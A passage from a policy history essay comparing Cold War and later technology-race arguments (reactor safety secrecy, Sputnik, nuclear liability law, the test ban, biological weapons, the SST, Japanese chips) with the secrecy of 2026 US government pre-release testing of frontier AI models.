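In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that, in the worst case, a severe accident about 30 miles from a large city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. They considered such an accident extremely unlikely but could not calculate its probability with any confidence.

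In 1964, as Congress prepared to renew the nuclear liability law, the AEC asked Brookhaven for an update. Companies were now planning much larger reactors, which would contain more radioactive material. In their working papers, the researchers estimated about 45,000 deaths in the worst case and suggested that the affected area could be the size of Pennsylvania.

The AEC never published the update. In 1965 it told the congressional committee on atomic energy that damage could be substantially greater than in the 1957 study, but did not provide the new figures. It released the papers only in 1973, after critics of nuclear power threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The papers did not reveal how to build a bomb, and the AEC did not need the born-secret rule to withhold them because it had left the study unfinished.

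AEC officials had an honest argument for withholding the results. The researchers had assumed that the main safety systems failed, and readers might have mistaken this worst case for a forecast. But the AEC could have published the numbers with that warning, as it had in 1957. Officials also discussed the results with the nuclear industry and worried about public reaction, so it is hard to believe that accuracy was their only concern.

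Publication might not have led to stricter rules. Congress had seen the alarming figures of 1957 and responded mainly by protecting the industry from lawsuits. But secrecy certainly kept outside scientists and people living near planned reactors from using the new figures while utilities were ordering the plants.

In both cases, secrecy helped the people who wanted to build quickly. Soviet secrecy made the rival look stronger than it was, and the AEC's silence made American reactors look less dangerous than its own researchers feared. Secrecy could also work against such people, if a government hid a rival's real lead or exaggerated a danger at home. But an agency that promotes a technology has more reason to publicize a rival's progress than its own accident studies.

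### Unreleased models and private tests

Published test scores cover only released models, but a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so the model can affect the race before outsiders know it exists. Outsiders also cannot tell whether American or Chinese labs are hiding stronger models. If American labs are, the American lead is larger than published scores suggest and some of the alarm is unnecessary. If Chinese labs are, the lead is smaller than the scores suggest and there is reason for more alarm.

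The US government tests some of these models. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the companies may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that officials can see how the models behave without them. Companies would be less willing to do this if the results became public. The center had already carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

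The government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government itself may miss models that companies use only internally. At White House meetings in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If companies follow this advice, they could be using a powerful model for months before officials examine it.

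### The secret testing framework

The June order told agencies to design a voluntary process for the government to examine AI companies' most capable models before release. An official said the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order did not require the administration to publish the framework, and the White House decided not to. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that companies outside the process, researchers and American allies would have to guess how it worked.

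Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because companies were already submitting new models for review. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly," according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

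The refusal came on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September. The government's letter included an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes:

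| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

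The government said it could not release even part of any record.

The text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the draft order are known to be secret. Most other statements about the framework are inferences or come from unnamed sources. Axios' sources said that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. They also said that a company's own employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review. These details may well be right, but nobody can check them against the text.

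Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the administration set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". That goes beyond the evidence, since Protect Democracy was suing partly to find out what authority the government claimed. The index does give the claim some support, because the only record the government identified as covering legal authority was the draft executive order, which it will not release.

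The claim that the process is a licensing system in all but name is also an inference, but a better supported one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI publicly confirmed the request. It has not said that it complied because of what happened to Anthropic, but any company would have noticed. The article also warns that a president could give only one political party early access, or favor a company in which he had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secrecy would make it difficult to find out.

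In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The Next Web reported their argument that secrecy helps the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. This is plausible, because the three leading labs saw a draft while smaller companies could not learn whether a future model would need review. But many smaller companies may never build a model capable enough to fall under the framework, and secrecy would put those companies at only a slight disadvantage.

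The withheld messages also show how much officials can do out of public view. Over 12 weeks, officials told AI labs which customers could have early access to powerful models. Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in the same month as the last of these messages.

The government's reasons for secrecy are stronger for some of these records than for others. A list of the banks and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model would help a thief choose targets and could reveal an AI company's customers to its competitors. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which kinds of models need review, who decides and how a company can appeal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, compares this with banking, where outsiders can learn what counts as a violation. Officials could publish such rules and still keep secret the test questions, the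 security flaws they find and the customer lists.

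## Nuclear power, space and weapons in the Cold War

Americans argued for decades that they had to beat the Soviet Union, and historians now have enough records to see what they got by arguing it. The danger is in crediting the race with everything that happened while it was on. Each law or decision therefore needs the same five questions:

1. What did people want when they said the United States was losing or had to win?
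2. What did the government do?
3. Had anyone drafted or started it before the alarm?
4. What else could explain it?
5. Was the result more spending, a new institution, looser rules or stricter ones?

The third question is usually the most revealing. If a bill already existed, the alarm may have got it passed, or passed sooner, but it wasn't the source of the idea. The fifth question matters because only looser or stricter rules count as regulatory outcomes, so even a very expensive project like a Moon rocket doesn't count.

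### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, told fellow Democrats that control of space meant control of the world. Within a year of the launch the United States had two new agencies and a large education program.

| | Date | What existed before Sputnik | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon office for long-range research | February 1958 | Separate missile and satellite projects in the Army, Navy and Air Force | New institution, spending |
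| National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA | July 29, 1958 | The same projects, plus a civilian aeronautics agency dating from 1915 | New institution, spending |
| National Defense Education Act | September 2, 1958 | Years of failed bills for federal aid to schools and colleges | Spending |

None of the three gave private companies significant new duties or freed them from old ones.

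In its history of the 1958 law, NASA (2023) says that Sputnik came "at exactly the right time" because the parts of a space program already existed and the crisis brought them together in one organization. *50 Years Ago* lists some of those parts, including the Navy's Vanguard, the Army's Jupiter and Juno, and an Air Force program called Man in Space. The government had also announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite. So alarm over Sputnik did more to change the speed and organization of the space program than to start it. The alarm also doesn't explain why NASA was a civilian agency. People worried about a military rival could just as easily have given the space program to the Air Force, but Eisenhower didn't want that.

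The education act is the clearest case of someone deliberately using the alarm over Sputnik. Bills for federal aid to education had failed for years because of disputes over federal control, church schools and racial segregation. After Sputnik, Stewart McClure, the clerk of a Senate committee, suggested promoting an education bill as a defense measure to improve its chances, according to *Is the national defense education act still in effect*. The bill's sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, put "defense" in its name.

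Writers disagree about how much Sputnik had to do with the bill. Peterson's (2019) encyclopedia entry gives the usual account, that Congress was responding to the satellite. FEE, a libertarian publisher, argues that officials misrepresented the circumstances to get federal control of education. The worry certainly predated Sputnik. Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* displays a *Parents' Magazine* article from November 1956, eleven months before the launch, about a coming international "brains race". The two accounts are compatible if Hill and Elliott wanted the bill anyway and Sputnik gave them the votes, which is probably what happened.

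The act's effects are also easy to exaggerate. According to a Senate history page reposted by Time.Graphics, college enrollment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, and many of those students could attend only because of the act's loans. But the baby boomers reached college age in that decade, so enrollment would have risen a great deal without the loans.

After President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, NASA's share of federal spending rose to about 4.4 percent in 1966, then fell to about 1 percent by 1975. The decline began three years before the first landing, while the race was officially still on. By then NASA had paid for most of the big construction, money was needed for the Vietnam War and new social programs, and the Soviets no longer looked likely to get to the Moon first. Public support weakened too, though it had never been as strong as people tend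 to remember. Pollsters in the 1960s mostly found that more people doubted the Moon program was worth the cost than thought it was, except around the landing itself. NASA survived the cuts and the weaker support, as Anthony Downs would have expected of an agency created in a burst of alarm.

### A race for nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the U.S. government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. When Congress held hearings in 1953 on letting companies into the industry, many witnesses talked about foreign rivals. Gordon Dean, the departing chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said it would be "a major setback" for the country to lose its lead in nuclear power. Thomas Murray, another commissioner, spoke that October of a "nuclear power race" and feared that countries short of energy would move closer to the Soviet Union if it won. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat,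 declared that the United States "will not take second place in the contest".

Other countries were making progress in nuclear power, but that did not necessarily mean the United States was doing badly. Attorney General Herbert Brownell pointed out in a 1957 speech that other countries had an easier task because their electricity cost more, so nuclear power could become competitive there sooner (Department of Justice, 1957).

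Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954. It let companies own reactors, though not the fuel, and gave them access to some secret research. It also required them to get licenses and made the AEC responsible for protecting public health and safety. The act loosened the rules, since private reactors had been illegal, but it also created the system that regulators later used to tighten them.

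Much of the work toward the law was under way before the talk of a nuclear power race. Companies had been studying secret reactor data since 1951, and Atomic Energy Commission staff had a draft law by May 1953. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the National Security Council had made competitive nuclear power a national goal in March 1953. Companies wanted access to the technology, and Eisenhower preferred private enterprise to government monopolies. These motives explain the content of the law well but the hurry less well, because the United States had plenty of coal and oil and didn't expect to need nuclear electricity for about a generation. The wish to stay ahead of the Soviets and the British explains why the government hurried anyway.

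A few years earlier, though, the same rivalry had kept companies out of reactor work. The AEC was starting to show industry its reactor work when the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949. The agency then gave priority to weapons and put industrial participation aside for a time.

The race argument got its hardest test in 1956, when Holifield and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, father of the later vice president, introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six large power reactors in different parts of the country. Gore said that losing to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic". Senator Estes Kefauver, who was running for president, said the country had "fallen woefully behind" the Soviets, the British and the French. Their warnings had some basis, as Britain opened Calder Hall, usually considered the first full-scale nuclear power station, that October.

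Lewis Strauss, now chairman of the AEC, did not deny that leadership mattered, but he argued that a crash program was a bad way to achieve it. It would commit scarce money and engineers to primitive, uneconomic designs and freeze the technology, as Press reported in *Development of Atom Power* (1956). Strauss wanted to keep building experimental prototypes of every promising type.

The Senate passed the bill in July by 49 votes to 40. Twelve days later the House killed it by voting 203 to 191 to send it back to committee.

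Participants and historians have explained the defeat differently. Senator Clinton Anderson, who supported the bill, blamed private power companies and coal interests, which saw any nuclear electricity as a threat (Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*). Holl and colleagues emphasize the long fight over public and private power. Strauss suspected that the Democrats wanted an "atomic TVA", a nuclear version of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that sold electricity in the South. Both explanations can be right, because the motion would have failed if seven members had switched sides. Some Democrats from coal states voted against their party, and most Republicans followed Eisenhower, who said privately that he would have vetoed the bill.

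The majority party in Congress made the race argument loudly and with some good evidence, but lost to domestic interests. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that warnings about a rival always succeed. It is less useful for predicting whether people can use such warnings to defeat regulation, because Gore and Holifield wanted the government to spend money and compete with private companies, which gave them powerful opponents.

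Sputnik didn't rescue their program. In the late 1950s the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a powerful congressional panel that included Holifield and Anderson, proposed 21 new reactors. Holl and colleagues note that the committee's only urgent concern was keeping the American lead. The AEC responded in 1960 with a ten-year plan that mostly continued its existing work. Kennedy then chose a crash program for space but not for reactors, and federal spending on demonstration reactors kept falling. Both technologies had supporters who said the Soviets might win, but the Soviets had achieved a series of public triumphs only with rockets.

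### A limit on liability

For companies that wanted to build reactors, the risk that an accident could bankrupt them was a more practical worry than the Soviets. By 1956 insurers had agreed to pool their money and offer about $60 million of cover for each reactor, four times the most they had offered any other industry, but nobody could be sure this was enough. The president of Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, said his company would build its reactor but wouldn't put fuel in it until someone solved the problem.

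AEC staff proposed that the government pay all damages above the private insurance. Senator Anderson, who had run an insurance agency, thought Congress would never approve unlimited payments. The Joint Committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested a limit of $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

The Price-Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed on September 2, 1957, used that number. Operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, the government would add up to $500 million, and nobody would owe the victims anything beyond the total. That total would have covered about 8 percent of the worst-case property damage in WASH-740, the accident study the AEC had published six months earlier.

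The race with the Soviet Union was probably not the main cause of the Price-Anderson Act. AEC commissioners told Congress that the reactor program would be delayed without the act, and the wish for world leadership helps explain why they cared. But the immediate cause was that utilities would not go ahead and insurers would not cover them, which could have happened without a Soviet rival. Congress could also have passed the bill in 1956, when both parties more or less agreed on it, but the Democratic leaders refused to bring it to a vote in retaliation for the defeat of the Gore-Holifield bill. They probably would not have accepted a year's delay if they had thought every month counted.

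People who wanted to beat the Soviets did not always want looser rules. Holifield, one of the most vocal of them, opposed the 1956 version of the liability bill because he thought it would encourage companies to take "blind risks with human lives". He wanted the government to build reactors faster, but at isolated sites and under its own supervision.

The 1957 act also made some rules stricter. In August 1956 the AEC had approved an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo despite doubts among its safety advisers, whose report it had not published. Members of the Joint Committee were furious. Congress therefore used the Price-Anderson Act to make the advisory committee permanent and to require it to publish its reports on proposed reactors. The act also required a public hearing before the AEC could approve construction. Congress added this scrutiny in the same law that protected companies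 from lawsuits, at a time when many of its members spoke of a race.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 some members of Congress considered splitting the AEC's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, between separate agencies. But nuclear engineers were scarce, and two agencies might have worked against each other while the industry was just starting.

The AEC's leaders cared more about promoting nuclear power than regulating it. Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The general manager wanted "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". The physicist Edward Teller, who had chaired the AEC's first reactor-safety committee, recalled friends calling it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Eisenhower's faith in private enterprise and the AEC's hopes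 for the technology are enough to explain these priorities, although rivalry with the Soviet Union was in the background.

The arrangement lasted twenty years, until President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The act assigned regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an Energy Research and Development Administration.

By then the AEC had lost much of its credibility. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC was not taking environmental damage seriously enough in its licensing. The AEC's own engineers had publicly disagreed about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Critics of nuclear power wanted a regulator that didn't also promote it. Supporters wanted the split for other reasons, especially after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. President Nixon had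 asked for one agency to develop all kinds of energy, and his administration expected a separate regulator to license plants faster.

The 1974 act mainly changed institutions. It made stricter rules more likely but contained few itself. Rivalry with the Soviets did not prevent the act or visibly cause it, and another foreign worry, dependence on imported oil, had more influence. Congress separated the two jobs only after relations with Moscow had improved, but by then there were also far more reactors and far more people living near them, so the timing alone doesn't show that better relations led to the change.

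### The test ban

Stricter rules did sometimes come while the rivalry was intense. In the 1950s the AEC defended open-air nuclear tests partly by arguing that falling behind the Soviets was more dangerous than *fallout*, the radioactive dust the tests spread around the world. Libby told Congress in 1957 that without a disarmament agreement the country had to accept the risk. Holifield accused the AEC of following a party line on fallout, which he summed up as "play it down".

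Even so, the AEC tightened its own radiation limits. From January 1961 it limited workers at the plants it licensed to an average of 5 rems a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose), about a third of the old maximum. Geneticists and the public had become more worried about low doses. The lower limit was also easy to meet. When outside experts first proposed it in 1956, Libby assured Strauss that "we now live within this new limit anyhow".

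Testing was harder to give up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped in late 1958, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961 and the Americans followed two weeks later. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Teller and others warned that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

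Historians give different weight to the causes of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Public fear of fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, though talks on a test ban had been going on since 1958. Kennedy also hoped to slow China's work on a bomb, and some historians see the treaty mostly as part of a larger bargain over Germany and nuclear weapons.

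The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty is a case of rivals accepting a stricter rule, but they gave up less than it might seem. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States keep testing vigorously underground, and the country carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The negotiators could agree to ban tests in the air because each side could detect them from a long way off. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered two or three a year and the Americans wanted at least seven, so they left underground tests out of the ban.

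### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had insisted it needed such weapons to match the Soviet ability to use them, and that Nixon rejected the argument. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons are still in dispute. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that officials feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon that would let small countries threaten a nuclear power. Secret American trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. On this account, Nixon gave up the weapons partly to mislead others into thinking they had little military use. The review adds that the government was under heavy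 criticism for spraying toxic herbicides in Vietnam. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson with persuading Nixon, some months later, to give up military research on toxins as well.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed. According to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from a University of Maryland research center, Britain proposed the treaty, the Soviets opposed it until 1971, and the two superpowers settled the final text. They removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection. Countries began signing the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

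At the end of 1971, just before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive secret expansion of its program. The program eventually included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants working under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Western governments didn't learn its full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

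The Soviet program went back to the 1920s, so the American decision did not start it. In 1938 a Soviet marshal boasted that his country was "fully prepared" to use germs against anyone who used them first. The puzzle is why the Soviet Union expanded its program just as the United States stopped its own.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) considers the strategic situation, how the Soviet military acquired weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology. Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West and wanted to work on genetic engineering, so they decided to "play the military card", as McClure did for American education. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg also found that Soviet officials wrongly believed the United States was still making anthrax weapons in secret. The two think this belief "may have led to the massive expansion"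 of the Soviet anthrax program (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

The evidence for all of this is thin. The Soviet documents are still classified, and most of the witnesses were scientists in the civilian part of the program who were not cleared to know the leadership's reasons. CISSM leaves the question of motive open.

People who believe that restraint helps the rival can cite this case. After the United States stopped its program, the Soviet Union expanded its own, then violated a treaty for well over a decade and lied about it. American officials had agreed to a treaty without inspections, so they could not have been sure of detecting the violations.

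But the United States doesn't seem to have lost anything by stopping. It still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and nobody has shown that the Soviet program won Moscow a concession or a military advantage. The program's best-documented victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died in 1979 after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. If the Soviets were partly reacting to an American program that didn't exist, a real one probably wouldn't have reassured them. The treaty still gave other countries a reason not to start their own programs.

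The case is strong evidence that a rival may not copy one's restraint, but much weaker evidence that restraint is therefore a mistake. The Soviet weapons were never tested in war, so the good outcome may have been partly luck. It also depended on the United States having another way to deter an attack. AI would be harder to give up than anthrax, because companies and armies have so many uses for it.

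## Supersonic aircraft, Japanese chips and encryption

The Soviet Union was a military enemy, but Americans have also argued that they had to beat allies and foreign companies. In the 1960s they wanted to build a better supersonic airliner than Britain and France. In the 1980s they feared losing computing to Japan. In the 1990s software companies warned that export controls were giving the encryption market to foreign competitors. As with the Cold War cases, it matters whether a plan existed before the alarm, and whether the result was spending or a change in the rules.

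### The race against Concorde

In November 1962 Britain and France announced that they would jointly build Concorde, a *supersonic transport* (SST), or airliner that flies faster than sound. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), told President Kennedy that month that if Concorde succeeded, the United States would lose its lead in civil aviation and more than 50,000 jobs. He added that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft.

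Halaby had been lobbying for an American SST since 1961, and his agency had sponsored research on one since 1960, so Concorde helped him argue for a project he already wanted. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, adds that Halaby had repeatedly turned down British proposals for a joint project, which helped push Britain into building Concorde with France.

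Diplomats were less excited. When the State Department asked ambassadors about the effect on America's image, George Kennan replied from Yugoslavia that flying to Paris in two hours instead of six was a "matter of supreme unimportance", according to the department's *Editorial Note*. The department advised against hurrying just to "win". But Pan American, the country's leading international airline, told officials that it was about to reserve six Concordes, although it wanted bigger and faster American planes. It announced the order on June 4, 1963, and Kennedy announced the American program the next day.

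Kennedy told Congress that the program might have to stop because of technical problems, poor economics or sonic booms that the public would not accept. A *sonic boom* is the explosive noise people hear when the shock wave from a supersonic aircraft reaches the ground. It follows the plane for as long as it flies faster than sound, along a strip tens of miles wide.

Alarm about Concorde had faded by 1964, when the project was running late and Britain's new government was thinking of pulling out. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who chaired the committee that now made the main decisions, thought a better American plane could arrive two or three years later and still sell well. In late 1965 two Air Force generals, who had taken over the FAA and its SST program, revived the alarm by collecting favorable reports about Concorde. It faded again in the spring of 1966, after the CIA reported engine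 trouble. Secret intelligence calmed the alarm here, unlike in the missile gap, though Horwitch notes that the later intelligence reports added little to what was publicly known.

In January 1966 Stephen Enke, an economist who advised McNamara, went to Paris and London to find out whether the American and Anglo-French supersonic programs could be slowed down in proportion. Officially, he was there to discuss economics and sonic booms. He thought the British might be willing, since they expected to lose money. His views leaked to the British press, and the FAA responded by gathering more evidence of Concorde's progress. Nothing came of the proposal, even though the governments were friendly and one of them partly regretted its airliner.

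Horwitch concludes that Concorde never worried officials enough to speed up the American program, but that at times it was a crucial shield that saved the program from its critics. Someone who looked only for projects the race had started would miss this effect.

### How the SST lost

In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. At the end, 73 percent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. But more than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 claimed damages, mostly for broken glass and plaster, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history first published in the 1970s.

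The booms in the test averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot of extra pressure. Boeing's final design would have produced about 2 pounds while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating. Boeing had planned wings that swung back at high speed, but the machinery was too heavy, and the FAA chose a much larger plane so that it might at least make money. An unnamed official told The New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

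William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard-MIT physics laboratory, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. He ran it from home in the evenings and used a homemade machine to address newsletters to its 4,000 members. Many newspapers reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear regular booms. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman considers the booms the key to the opponents' eventual victory.

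President Nixon ordered two reviews of the SST program in 1969. In one, a panel found that the foreign competition that had prompted the program was not materializing. In the other, a group under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended canceling it. Nixon continued the program anyway because he wanted the country "to continue to lead the world in air transport". The administration kept Garwin's report secret until long after the debate ended. Representative Henry Reuss got the other review's documents released, but Congress approved that year's funding by about the same wide margin as before. Because few voters cared about the SST at the time, good evidence against it was not enough to stop it.

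That changed in 1970, an election year in which pollution became a major national issue and money was tight. Laurence Moss, a young engineer, helped bring the program's opponents together in the Coalition Against the SST. The opponents were good at putting technical figures in terms politicians could picture. Garwin, for example, testified that the SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. The figure comes from a difference of 17 decibels, which is a factor of about 50 (10^1.7) in sound energy.

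The opponents also answered the jobs argument. The Transportation Department had sent members of Congress a map of how much their states would earn from SST contracts. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, made a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. Fifteen well-known economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, came out against the program. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that exhaust from a fleet of 500 SSTs might damage the ozone layer.

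Nixon still defended the plane as a matter of leadership. After the House narrowly approved its funding in 1970, he said that it had been a mark of America's greatness "to maintain technological leadership" (Nixon, in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*). The votes went as follows:

| Date | Chamber | For SST funding | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
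| December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| March 18, 1971 | House, first vote | 204 | 217 |
| March 18, 1971 | House, final vote | 204 | 215 |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate, attempted revival | 37 | 58 |

The House votes in March were on $134 million for prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). In May, the Senate removed another $85.3 million that would have kept the project going (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*).

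Nixon lobbied hard before the Senate's March vote. He wrote to Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, that he was saving a naval shipyard on her state's border. She showed the letter to reporters and voted no. Clinton Anderson, who had helped write the 1957 nuclear liability law, switched to opposing the SST and said his mail had run heavily against it, according to TIME's *THE CONGRESS*. Seventeen Republicans voted against Nixon's position.

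The March defeats were close, and three senators or six representatives could have reversed the result in their chamber by changing sides. Nearly half of Congress still backed the program, so the race argument had persuaded them or at least had not driven them away. The argument also had help from Boeing and from Washington State's two powerful senators. *The Supersonic Transport* attributes the defeat to public attention to noise and pollution, after which most members turned against the program because they had better uses for the money.

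The United States lost very little by dropping out. Britain and France built only 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union only 17 Tu-144s, and both programs needed huge subsidies, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts*. American companies continued to dominate the airliner business for years, and Europe's serious challenge eventually came from Airbus, which sold subsonic jets.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

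Congress's votes ended a subsidy but changed nobody's legal duties. Regulation came in 1973, when the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. In 1969 the Nixon administration had promised, as a concession to the SST's critics, that the plane would not fly at supersonic speeds over the country. By 1973 there was no American SST for the rule to hurt, and the airlines most affected were those planning to fly Concorde. The FAA therefore did not have to choose between protecting the public and helping an American competitor.

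The race argument returned half a century later. In a June 2025 order, President Trump wrote that outdated rules on supersonic flight were "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries" (Federal Register's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025)). Concorde had retired in 2003, and no foreign airline was flying supersonic passenger planes.

In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit on sonic boom pressure of 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, about a twelfth of the average in the Oklahoma City tests. It argued that newer aircraft and flying techniques can stop booms from reaching the ground. Better technology is a stronger reason for changing the rule than a race with no identified rival, and the proposal keeps most of the protection that people wanted in 1973.

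### Alarm over Japan

Americans had much more evidence of a Japanese lead. In 1975 American companies that made chips for sale had the entire US market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. By 1986 they had 5 percent, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Intel and Motorola left the DRAM business. The market-share figures overstate the collapse somewhat because they leave out IBM, which made chips for its own use and was the world's largest producer. There was also a worldwide slump, in which American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985–86 and their Japanese competitors lost about $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor.

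Japan's Fifth Generation project caused alarm for different reasons. The government planned to spend about $500 million over ten years on new computers and AI software. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, praised the project at a 1981 conference in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments to warn about it. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that Japan was trying to become the world's dominant industrial power and that the United States needed a large project of its own.

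In fact the Japanese planned basic research and no commercial products. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that Feigenbaum was trying to revive funding for American AI. Military funders had cut it in the 1970s after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, so he warned of a threat from Japan instead of making another promise. Concern spread beyond the United States. Britain started a $500 million program, and a European program followed with a budget of $1.5 billion for its first five years.

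The main American responses to Japan fall into different categories:

| Measure | Kind of result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon AI and computing program (1983) | Spending | Ended in 1993 |
| National Cooperative Research Act (1984) | Looser antitrust rules | Still in force, and broader since 1993 |
| Semiconductor agreement with Japan (1986) | Trade restrictions and a sales target | Lost its main price rules in 1991, expired in 1996 |
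| Sematech, a research consortium of chip companies (1987) | Subsidy | Federal funding ended in 1996 |
| Exon-Florio amendment (1988) | Investment controls | Still in force, and stricter since 2007 and 2018 |

The Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to cost $1 billion over a decade, is the clearest response to the Fifth Generation. Garvey also counts the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint research company that American firms founded in 1982. The 1983 book can't have prompted its founding, though the earlier news from Tokyo could have.

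Under antitrust law, if a court found that competitors had used a joint research venture to harm competition, they might have to pay three times the damages. The National Cooperative Research Act required courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and it limited what companies would owe to the actual damages if they told the government about the venture in advance. In 1993 Congress extended this treatment to joint production.

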